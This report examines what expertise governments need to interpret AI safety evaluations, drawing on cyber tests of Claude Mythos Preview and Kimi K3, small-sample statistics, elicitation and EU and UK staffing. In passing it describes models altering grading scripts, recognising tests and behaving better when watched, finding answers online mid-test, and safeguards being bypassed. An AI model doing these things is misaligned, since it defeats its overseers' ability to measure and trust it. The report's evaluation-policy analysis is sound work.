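# The minimum national expertise needed to interpret and act on AI safety evaluations

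## What must a government be able to do with an AI safety evaluation?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Governments care about the results mainly because of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A frontier model that can find bugs in a company's software can use the same skills to find a way into the company's network, and skills in chemistry and biology can similarly be used for both good and harm.

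Most countries have no frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most advanced AI models. Training these models takes very large clusters of specialised chips, the electricity to run them, research staff that few firms have, and billions of dollars from investors willing to wait for a return. These resources are concentrated mostly in the United States and China. Officials elsewhere usually learn about a model's dangers from tests that others have run. They still have to decide how far to trust the results and what to tell their hospitals, banks and power companies.

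### What evaluations measure, and who runs them

The UK government, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defined evaluations as thorough assessments of a system's "safety-relevant properties". It listed abilities useful to an attacker, the strength of safeguards, tendencies such as deceiving human operators, and wider social harms such as bias and manipulation.

A capability test shows whether a model can do something when people push it to. For example, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports how the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a model that the US company Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026. AISI built a simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, and directed the model to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for it. Mythos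 Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

A behaviour test measures what a model does without being told to. Suppose testers give a model a programming task, leave the script that marks the work within its reach, and count how often it alters the script instead of fixing the program. The model is clearly able to alter the script, and the test measures how inclined it is to do so. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, want evaluators in high-risk settings to distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the work of more than 100 independent experts. Its press release, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, warned that some models can now tell a test from real use and change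 their behaviour accordingly. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how a model will behave in real use.

A safeguard test measures how well a developer has blocked access to a model's harmful abilities. Testers might write several hundred disguised requests for help with a nerve agent and count how many get a useful answer. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), urges evaluators to report a model's underlying harmful abilities separately from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. An official needs both results, because a high score for harmful abilities may have been measured with safeguards off, in a version of the model that the public might never be able to use.

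Developers run most of these tests themselves and publish the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), complains that safety claims "still rely entirely" on tests by the companies or vendors they choose. The complaint is largely fair, though "entirely" goes too far given AISI's work with Mythos Preview. Independent organisations also do some testing, and some work with governments. Scale, a private AI company, built a test of chemistry risks with the US government's testing centre, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Governments also have their own reasons to test. When the UK set up its institute, it argued that company research followed no common standard of quality, and that only governments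 could test for some national security risks because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge.

The UK government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in early 2025, according to an OECD database entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). AISI is a research organisation inside the science ministry. It has no regulatory role and is not responsible for whether a company releases a model.

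The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since been renamed CAISSI, and the new name includes "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that the center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

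The European Commission launched its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the EU's AI Act, and later gave it the duties of a safety institute. This made it the only safety institute in the group with regulatory powers, according to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. The Commission can enforce the Act from 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Other governments use what these bodies publish, so they depend on the bodies continuing to publish. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, reported that CAISSI had stopped releasing its research. Draft guidance did appear later that month, but a ministry that had planned to rely on American test reports would have been unsure that autumn whether it would get them.

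### From a test to a decision

The steps between the Mythos Preview test result and the letters sent to executives are public and took about two weeks.

The test required security experts to build a network realistic enough to be informative, and engineers to get the model working at full strength inside it, which is called elicitation. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. Three in ten is therefore better read as the model's result within that limit than as the most it could do.

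Writing the report called for a different skill, judging what conclusions a test supports. The AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. It would not say the same of well-defended systems, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI was just as careful in interpreting a failure. The model did not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial control systems. Someone had to examine where its attempts failed to know that it had got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part, so the result showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

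On 15 April, the UK's science secretary and security minister wrote to business leaders that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any it had assessed before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). Six days later, an executive at the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services that the same model was "incrementally more capable", based on the same evaluation (Black, 2026, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*). AISI used neither phrase in its published account, where it called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". The ministers also left out the caveat about well-defended systems.

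Kendall and Jarvis's figure for the pace of progress raises a similar problem. They wrote that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* gives AISI's February estimate for cyber capabilities as 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate means an eightfold increase and the second slightly less than sixfold. At this stage, a government needs someone who can translate a technical finding into plain words without overstating or understating it, and who is involved closely enough in drafting the minister's words to object if they are wrong.

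Turning the finding into a decision took more knowledge of law and the industry than of AI. In her letter, Black told operators to assess the risks from frontier models under the security duties they already had, pointed them to an existing government framework for doing so, and promised that Ofcom would check on progress. Writing the letter required knowing operators' duties to the regulator and what they could realistically change.

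All of this had to be repeated almost immediately. By mid-May, AISI had tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The April report's Cooling Tower result was already out of date.

### Four levels of capacity

No government needs all of those skills in-house. It helps to sort them into four levels, each more demanding than the last. These levels don't come from an official scheme, and others divide the subject differently. Pozniak and Sania, for instance, use six governance capacities from earlier research, including access, verification and security. Those capacities are different kinds of work, whereas the four levels describe how deeply a government can examine a piece of evidence.

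1. Reading a report critically. An official at this level can go through AISI's account and notice the missing defenders, the token limit and the small number of attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The rise to six in ten a month later therefore does not prove on its own that the newer version was better, though its first completions of Cooling Tower strengthen the case.

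2. Checking its evidence. Staff go behind the summary, ask for the logs and scoring rules, and compare the result with what other testers found. The research group Epoch AI did a version of this in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, where it collected the public evidence on Mythos Preview to see whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Sceptics had pointed out that a rival model, GPT-5.5, did about as well on a range of cyber tests. Work like this does not require access to the model, but public documents only go so far.

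3. Repeating its tests. Staff run the evaluation themselves and see whether they get the same answer. They need the test environment, computing power, people who can do the elicitation, and a suitable kind of access to the model. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, remove the last obstacle. NIST lists among its published work an evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026, and a later one of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

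4. Designing new tests. A government needs this when the old tests wear out, or when nobody has tested for the thing it fears. AISI built The Last Ones because its earlier exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag", measured single skills in isolation. Mythos Preview was already succeeding at 73 per cent of the expert-level ones. AISI then concluded that simulations without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart, and planned harder ones. Methods matter here too: the draft guidance of November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), deals with measuring uplift, meaning how much more people can do with an AI system's help than without it.

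Few states seem to be near the top of this ladder. The World Internet Conference reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 40 per cent had stable arrangements for red teaming (organised attempts to find a system's weaknesses), system-level evaluation and safety auditing, while about two-thirds had them for setting standards. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, which suggests that the worldwide share is lower. The grades are rough because they rest on one group's reading of public documents, but the gap between standard-setting and testing is easy to believe. A red team takes specialists, tools and years of steady funding, whereas a ministry can write a standard with a committee.

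### The decision sets the minimum

How much expertise a government needs depends on what it plans to do with the result. The two main considerations are whether the decision would change if the finding were somewhat wrong, and how much damage a mistake would cause.

The least demanding response to an evaluation is general security advice, because it doesn't depend on the exact result. On 23 April 2026 New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, issued advice for senior leaders and network defenders in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026). Its companion notice, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, recommended that organisations review their security controls and make sure they could detect and contain an intruder. That advice is sound whether Mythos Preview succeeds three times in ten or six. In the British letters, Kendall and Jarvis likewise asked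 businesses for measures that experts already recommended against ordinary attacks, so it probably did little harm that one letter said "substantially" where the other said "incrementally".

A health ministry advising hospitals on an AI product, such as one that drafts discharge letters, is in a similar but slightly harder position. Its staff must be able to judge whether the developer's tests resemble work on a ward, and to ask for missing results. They do not need to build a simulated network. Critical reading with some checking of evidence is usually enough, because hospitals can try the product on a small scale, doctors can check the letters, and the ministry can correct its advice the next month. The ministry should be more careful if it wants to tell hospitals that a product is safe, because that requires much stronger evidence than telling them to update their software. The UK government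 said from the start that its institute would not designate any system "safe".

Purchasing calls for a moderate level of scrutiny. NIST reports an agreement under which its testing centre supports evaluation when US federal agencies buy AI systems. A buyer can generally reject a product without proving that it is dangerous, so some doubt is acceptable. But one poor choice may affect dozens of offices, so someone should check the evidence behind the vendor's summary before the purchase.

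Ordering a developer to withdraw a model is much harder, because the decision depends on whether the finding is correct. The developer knows the model better than anyone and has a strong incentive to argue that the test was unfair. Businesses that have built on the model lose it immediately. But if the finding is right and the government hesitates, the harm may be impossible to undo. Besides understanding the report, the government should at least be able to check the underlying evidence, and it will want to repeat the decisive test or have someone it trusts repeat it. Whether it has the legal power to give such an order is a separate matter.

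A government may also have little time to decide. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. If a government takes six months to establish whether a closed model is dangerous, anyone may be able to download a similar model by then, and its developer cannot recall the copies people have already made.

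## How can a reader without expertise misjudge an evaluation?

On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, then still called CAISI, published a short joint report on the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Journalists drew opposite messages from it. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) led with the model's score of 32.2 per cent on a hacking test, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* led with the model's takeover of a practice network. Both headlines are accurate, but a minister who saw only one of them would have been too relaxed or too worried. Reading the report itself would have helped, but a newcomer could still make many other mistakes in interpreting it.

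### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before that deadline and covers only a small set of tests.

One test was ExploitBench, a public collection of 41 real security flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. The best possible result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command they choose on the target. The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step company network that AISI had used on Mythos Preview in April, again with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

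| Result | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Full code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete takeovers of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the previous month. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network on average.

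The 32 per cent is the easiest of these figures to misread. Kimi K3 never got as far as full code execution, but a newcomer would naturally conclude that it builds a complete attack about a third of the time, because a chart caption in the report refers to a "success rate" and describes ExploitBench as a measure of the ability to develop "end-to-end exploits". *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides an attack into 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty line of code, through crashing the program, to taking control of it, and a model earns credit for each one. The lowest milestones are easy to reach. In Lee and Brumley's own trials, every model reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws, partly because the model also receives the software maker's fix, which shows where the fault lies. The test therefore measures how well a model can attack organisations that are slow to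 install updates, not whether it can discover flaws that nobody knows about.

Another chart in the report places models on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by ten multiplies the chance of success by less than ten. A model that solves 10 per cent of tasks has odds of 1 to 9, and a gain of 400 points raises its success rate to about 53 per cent. The same gain takes a model from 50 to 91 per cent, which is less than double.

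### How much 41 tasks and ten attempts can show

A model that sometimes succeeds can still score zero in 41, so a reader who takes that result to mean "Kimi K3 cannot do this" may be wrong. If the model's true success rate on flaws like these were 1 per cent, it would fail on any one flaw with probability 0.99 and on all 41 with probability 0.99^41, which is 0.66. It would therefore score zero about two times in three. The chance of 41 straight failures is 12 per cent if the true rate is 5 per cent, and about 5 per cent, the conventional statistical cutoff, if the true rate is 7 per cent. The upper limit on the true rate at 95 per cent confidence is thus about 7 per cent, or 1 − 0.05^(1/41) as a formula. An official can estimate this limit in a meeting by dividing three by the number of trials, which gives 7.3 per cent here.

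The result is compatible with a model that could take over the target through as many as one flaw in every fifteen or so. Even that limit assumes that the 41 flaws are like independent draws from a larger pool of similar ones, but they all come from one browser component and differ in difficulty. A health ministry can learn little from them about flaws in patient record software. In February 2026, NIST published a statistical method that in many cases gives more precise estimates of uncertainty, and tried it on results from 22 models across three benchmarks. A ministry does not need to apply such methods itself, but someone there should recognise when a report has no error bars, or has error bars that cover only part of the uncertainty.

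The network attack raises a different problem, because ten attempts are very few. One success in ten fits a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, can help judge whether Kimi K3 is clearly worse than the closed model that succeeded six times in ten. Under the test's starting assumption, the two models are equally good, so any seven of their 20 combined attempts were equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 77,520 ways of choosing seven attempts from 20. Kimi K3 gets one success or none in 2,220 of these, and the closed model does in another 2,220. If the models were equally good, the probability of a gap at least this wide would therefore be 4,440 out of 77,520, or about 0.06.

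The same calculation gives 2,490 out of 125,970, or about 0.02, when the comparison is with the model that had seven successes in ten. Many researchers call a difference statistically significant when this figure is below 0.05, so a single extra success makes the difference significant. That is a good reason not to treat results just above and just below 0.05 as very different.

Even so, the finding that Kimi K3 was well behind still holds. If the models were equal, the gap between 0 and 20 out of 41 would arise by chance less than once in a million times. The average step reached, 17 against 28.5, also uses information from all the attempts that fell short. The count of complete takeovers makes the best headline but is the weakest of the supporting evidence.

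A reader who learns that a model fails nine times out of ten may be too easily reassured. One success is enough to show that the model can take over such a network, and an attacker can try again. If the true success rate is 10 per cent, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 65 per cent. UK AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a full 100-million-token attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. At a similar price, ten attempts with Kimi K3 would cost less than $500. Real networks have defenders who might notice the first failure, so the 65 per cent figure does not apply to them directly.

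### Safeguards on, safeguards off

The testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models so that refusals would not hide their abilities. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison of 76 per cent with 32 per cent therefore measures underlying ability, and is a poor guide to what a criminal could get from each model. The American models sold to the public have their safeguards on and should refuse much of this work, but anyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets roughly what the testers had and can remove whatever restraint remains. For a bank worried about ordinary criminals, Kimi K3 may be the more pressing problem even though it is the weaker model.

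A reader can also wrongly assume that a model's safeguards will stop an attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. An official therefore also needs evidence of how hard a model's safeguards are to get around.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, the University of Surrey academics Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) summarise the Kimi K3 results in a paragraph and add two caveats that show what a specialist notices. The first is the difference in safeguards. The second is that Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone, because the way the model was hosted limited what the testers could run, while the other models' ratings draw on many more tasks. The chart shows Kimi K3 as a point like the others, and only its longer error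 bar hints at the second caveat.

Other tasks can give a different impression. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular ran the model on its own machines and found strong performance on short technical challenges, including some in browser exploitation. This finding is compatible with the government result because the tasks and scoring were different. An official who has read one report on a model's "cyber capability" has therefore learned only how the model performed on one selection of tasks.

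### Weak elicitation

A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not bring out its full ability. Testers can miss an ability simply by stopping the model too early. In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI ran models with a range of token limits, and none completed The Last Ones, a test that involves taking over a network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported, in good faith, that no model could take over the network.

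The token limit also affects estimates of progress. AISI measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete four times out of five, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had used the lower limit to estimate that cyber abilities double every 4.7 months. With the higher limit, the trend among the past year's models was about 60 per cent steeper, which would shorten a doubling time by more than a third. The British ministers' figure of four months may therefore be too long. Extra computing does not raise every score. On a medical benchmark, all the models levelled off within their usual limit. AISI suspects that it helps mainly when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

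The 100-million-token limit matters for Kimi K3 as it did for Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven earlier models on this network and one other, and found no level of computing at which performance stopped improving, so Kimi K3 might well do better with more tokens. Even if its scores stopped rising, that would not prove the model had reached its limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a test's own rules can stop extra computing from helping, and recommends that testers report scores across a range of computing budgets.

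The instructions and tools given to a model also affect its results. Lee and Brumley ran ExploitBench with and without automatic reminders, for instance to submit partial work. With reminders, GPT-5.5 reached the middle level of the ladder on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended its attempts early. Giving every model the same set-up can still favour some of them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, concludes that a capability claim without details of the set-up is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

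The right amount of elicitation depends on which attackers a government is worried about. UK AISI varies it to represent attackers with different skills and resources, since a novice can't get as much out of a model as a professional can. A government worried about hostile states should look for the strongest elicitation available, while one worried about teenagers might learn more from weaker elicitation.

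Testers can also inflate a score by repeatedly adjusting their instructions on the same questions they later use for scoring, because the instructions may end up suiting only those questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation. The paper, written by the testing bodies of ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, suggests as a starting point using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustment and keeping the rest for the final score. With a small benchmark of 41 tasks, that would leave only about ten for the final score, and zero successes in ten would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 26 per cent.

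### Leaked tests and models that recognise a test

A reader can't tell from a high score alone whether a model saw the test in training or the test was too easy. Models learn from internet text, so if a test's questions and answers are online, a model may have seen them, and its score then partly measures memory. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one expert said that when every model scores 95 per cent, the companies may be training on the test. Such scores can also mean that the test has become too easy. In May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in UK AISI's narrow cyber suite, so UK AISI could no longer use it to find the models' limits.

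Lee and Brumley put ExploitBench's code online in May, along with transcripts of publicly available models attempting it, so the test could leak into training data. A leak would raise a model's score, so it cannot explain Kimi K3's zero. But high scores need closer scrutiny, especially those of models trained since May.

Keeping questions secret reduces the risk. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Old public tests stay in use partly because new questions can be very expensive in the riskiest fields. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cyber benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian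 and North Korean governments.

Models can also score well without doing the task, for instance by finding the answers online during the test. A reader can't tell this from the total score, so somebody has to read the logs, or read a sample and scan the rest with software.

A model that recognises a test can hold back, which can distort the result of an ability test as well as a behaviour test. Testers usually look for signs of recognition in the reasoning that the model writes out. Suppose a model remarks in 20 of 100 runs that the scenario looks artificial and behaves well in all 20, but breaks a rule in 8 of the other 80. The overall rate of misbehaviour is 8 per cent, but the rate in runs where the model gave no sign of suspicion is 10 per cent. The rate in real use could be higher still, since the model may have been suspicious in some of those 80 runs without writing it down. The International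 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, and that measuring unspoken awareness is an open research problem. An official should therefore distrust a report that rules out test recognition merely because no model mentioned it.

### When testers find nothing dangerous

Success in an ability test is stronger evidence than failure. Kimi K3's one takeover in ten attempts proves that it can take over a network, at least a weakly defended one. If all ten attempts had failed, the testers could have concluded only that it did not succeed under those conditions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Some faults also appear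 only after release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI agents that rely on outdated information, which testing before release may miss.

Some readers make the opposite mistake and treat every gap in the testing as evidence of a hidden danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that the limits of testing create uncertainty, but "they do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists". A minister who hears "we found nothing" should ask how hard the testers looked and where they did not look. The answers might justify a further test or a temporary precaution, depending on how harmful a mistake would be.

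Moonshot's announcement of its next model could have falsely reassured a reader without expertise. On 24 October the company introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It published the weights in November. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Both statements may be true, since Moonshot could have started from an even more capable version. But a reader can't judge what "reduced" means without knowing what the company compared the model with, how it measured the difference, and whether users can undo the reduction once they have the weights. An official still relying on July's "significantly below"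 would also have been using a finding about a different model.

### Questions to put to any report

Official guidance gives readers of evaluation reports only limited help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its document for testers and did not cover how to interpret results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance mainly for technical staff, though NIST also invited procurement specialists and other readers of evaluations to comment.

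*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes requiring developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as the assumption that the test tasks are good proxies for the real danger. It also proposes that regulators halt development if the justification is inadequate. By the paper's own account, many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so the rule could stop a great deal of work on frontier models. A government unwilling to halt development can still require developers to put their assumptions in writing.

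Anyone can read the questions below aloud. The expertise lies in recognising a bad answer.

| Question | An answer that should worry the official | Skill needed to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Which real danger do the tasks represent? | "It is the standard benchmark." | Knowledge of the field, such as network security or biology |
| What exactly counts as a success? | A percentage with no account of partial credit | Ability to read scoring rules and, if necessary, code |
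| How many tasks and attempts were there, and what true rates fit the result? | A ranking of models without error bars | Basic statistics |
| Which safeguards were on, for each model? | "We used the default settings." | Knowledge of how companies release and host models |
| How much computing and which tools did the model have, and was the score still rising at the end? | One score at one limit | Hands-on experience of running AI agents |
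| Did the testers adjust their method on the questions they scored? | "We kept improving the instructions until the results were good." | Experimental design |
| Could the model have seen the answers or found a shortcut? | "Nobody has read the logs." | Machine learning, and patience with transcripts |
| How did the testers look for signs that the model recognised the test? | "It never mentioned being tested." | Experience with behaviour tests |
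| What did the testers leave out, and why? | "We found no significant risks." | Knowledge of the field and of likely attackers |
| Which version does the result describe, and what has come out since? | The model's name without a version or date | Regular attention to new releases |

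## How many technical staff are needed, and with what skills?

Reading every important evaluation report is less than a full-time job, but it takes more than one person, because hardly anyone knows enough machine learning, statistics, network security, biology and law to recognise a bad answer in all five. The team also needs cover when people fall ill, go on holiday or leave for better-paid work. In a small country, the size of the team usually depends more on these needs for varied skills and cover than on the amount of work.

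### Who works at the existing bodies

The British and European teams' headcounts are hard to compare because AISI does research and has no power over companies, whereas the AI Office enforces a law.

The AI Security Institute reports having over 100 technical staff, including senior people formerly at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the institute employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Nearly two-thirds therefore did other work.

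Published staff counts for the EU vary. Before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to use them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, replied that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the end of July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported a team of 38. In September, the New York Times counted about 40 people in the safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act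 Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

These are probably counts of the same unit, taken at different times or under different rules about whom to include. The safety unit works alongside a unit for regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined total of 71 for the two, which would mean about 35 people in the compliance unit.

| Body or unit | Staff | Whom the number covers |
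|---|---|---|
| AISI, August 2025 | about 250 | Everyone |
| AISI, August 2025 | about 90 | Technical staff |
| AISI, 2026 | over 100 | Technical staff |
| AI Office, 2026 | over 140 | Everyone |
| AI Office safety and compliance units, summer 2026 | 71 | Everyone in the two units |
| AI Office safety unit, 2026 | 36 to just over 40 | Everyone in the unit, most with technical backgrounds |

The closest like-for-like comparison is between AISI's technical staff and the safety unit's. If the unit has 40 members and "most" means at least 21, AISI has between two and a half and five times as many technical staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, also arrived at a ratio of five around the end of 2024, but he compared all of AISI's staff, over 150 people, with only the 30 or so people at the AI Office who were implementing the AI Act. The office had about 85 staff at the time,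 so comparing total staff would have given a ratio of less than two to one.

Another government cannot use these numbers to work out how many people it needs. AISI designs new tests and runs large experiments, including one on how AI models persuade people. The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, by Transformer's count. A health ministry deciding whether to trust a test report has far less to do.

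### The call for 160 EU staff

In the debate about the EU AI Office, the number 160 has referred both to the whole office's staff and to the staff needed for only part of its work. In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. More recently, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for "GPAI supervisory capacity", according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). This second figure covers the people who supervise the companies behind general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, but not staff who do other work, such as promoting the use of AI in European industry.

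In the summer of 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030, according to the Czech technology site AI Founders (*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026). The letter probably used Pour Demain's definition, which counts the 71 people now in the safety and compliance units, so 160 would be a little more than double. The article instead compares 160 with the existing team of 36, which suggests a more than fourfold increase. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, reported that its director had signed what was probably the same letter, along with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. That letter urged the Commission to make full use of its powers over the riskiest general-purpose models.

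Pour Demain justified the increase by saying that the office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Christoph compares the office with the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team had more people and could build on years of experience with competition law, while the AI Office has a small unit and few qualified outside evaluators to call on. A single hiring call for the platform team, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the Digital Services Act Enforcement Team* (2025), was for about 60 recruits, nearly as many as the 71 people in the AI Office's two units. The AI Office's duties have also grown to include supervising AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large platforms and search engines.

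AI Founders expects the EU, with so few officials, to act mainly on complaints rather than check companies systematically. That is plausible, and relying on complaints is a serious weakness in a regulator, because customers may not notice a model's most dangerous faults.

Still, more staff would fix only part of the problem. According to Uuk, Voss complained in autumn 2026 that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to fast-changing developments, and a larger office could keep the same methods. Not every new recruit will test models, either. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan for 53 more people to centralise enforcement and manage a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under supervision. Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 additional posts in the safety and compliance units during 2027. If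 it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have 111 people, 49 short of the target.

Christoph does not report a workload calculation behind the figure of 160 staff, so other governments can't simply scale it to their own size. Much of the work also comes from the AI Act, and a country without such a law would not need most of those staff. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the office has to keep up a dialogue with them, examine their documents and be ready to fine them.

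### The skills a team needs

The European Commission (2026) advertised for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals to work in the AI Office's safety and compliance units. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, the technology specialists analyse the risks of models and investigate possible infringements in teams that include several professions. A government that only reads evaluations needs a similar mix of skills but fewer people.

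Machine learning engineers do the elicitation in a test. On a team that runs no tests, they are the most likely to notice when someone else's test went wrong, such as when a tool crashed and ended the model's attempts early. They also help draft rules. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that setting a computing threshold or specifying what an auditor must be able to inspect requires people who know how companies train and release models.

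A statistician works out which conclusions a few attempts can support, and how many more are needed for a firm conclusion. This is rarely a full-time job. Many machine learning engineers can do it, but the ministry should check for this skill at the interview, since many published AI results lack error bars.

The cybersecurity specialist should have experience attacking or defending real networks. Someone with that experience can judge how closely a simulated company with no defenders resembles a hospital where half the machines run old software and one administrator watches the alarms.

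Biology and chemistry need separate specialists, because a virologist may be unable to judge whether a model's proposed route to a nerve agent would work. Both specialists should have laboratory experience, because a model can answer written questions about a virus correctly and still be of little use to someone who cannot keep cells alive. A technology ministry is unlikely to employ such people already, but they may well work elsewhere in government, such as in a public health laboratory or the office that handles the country's duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

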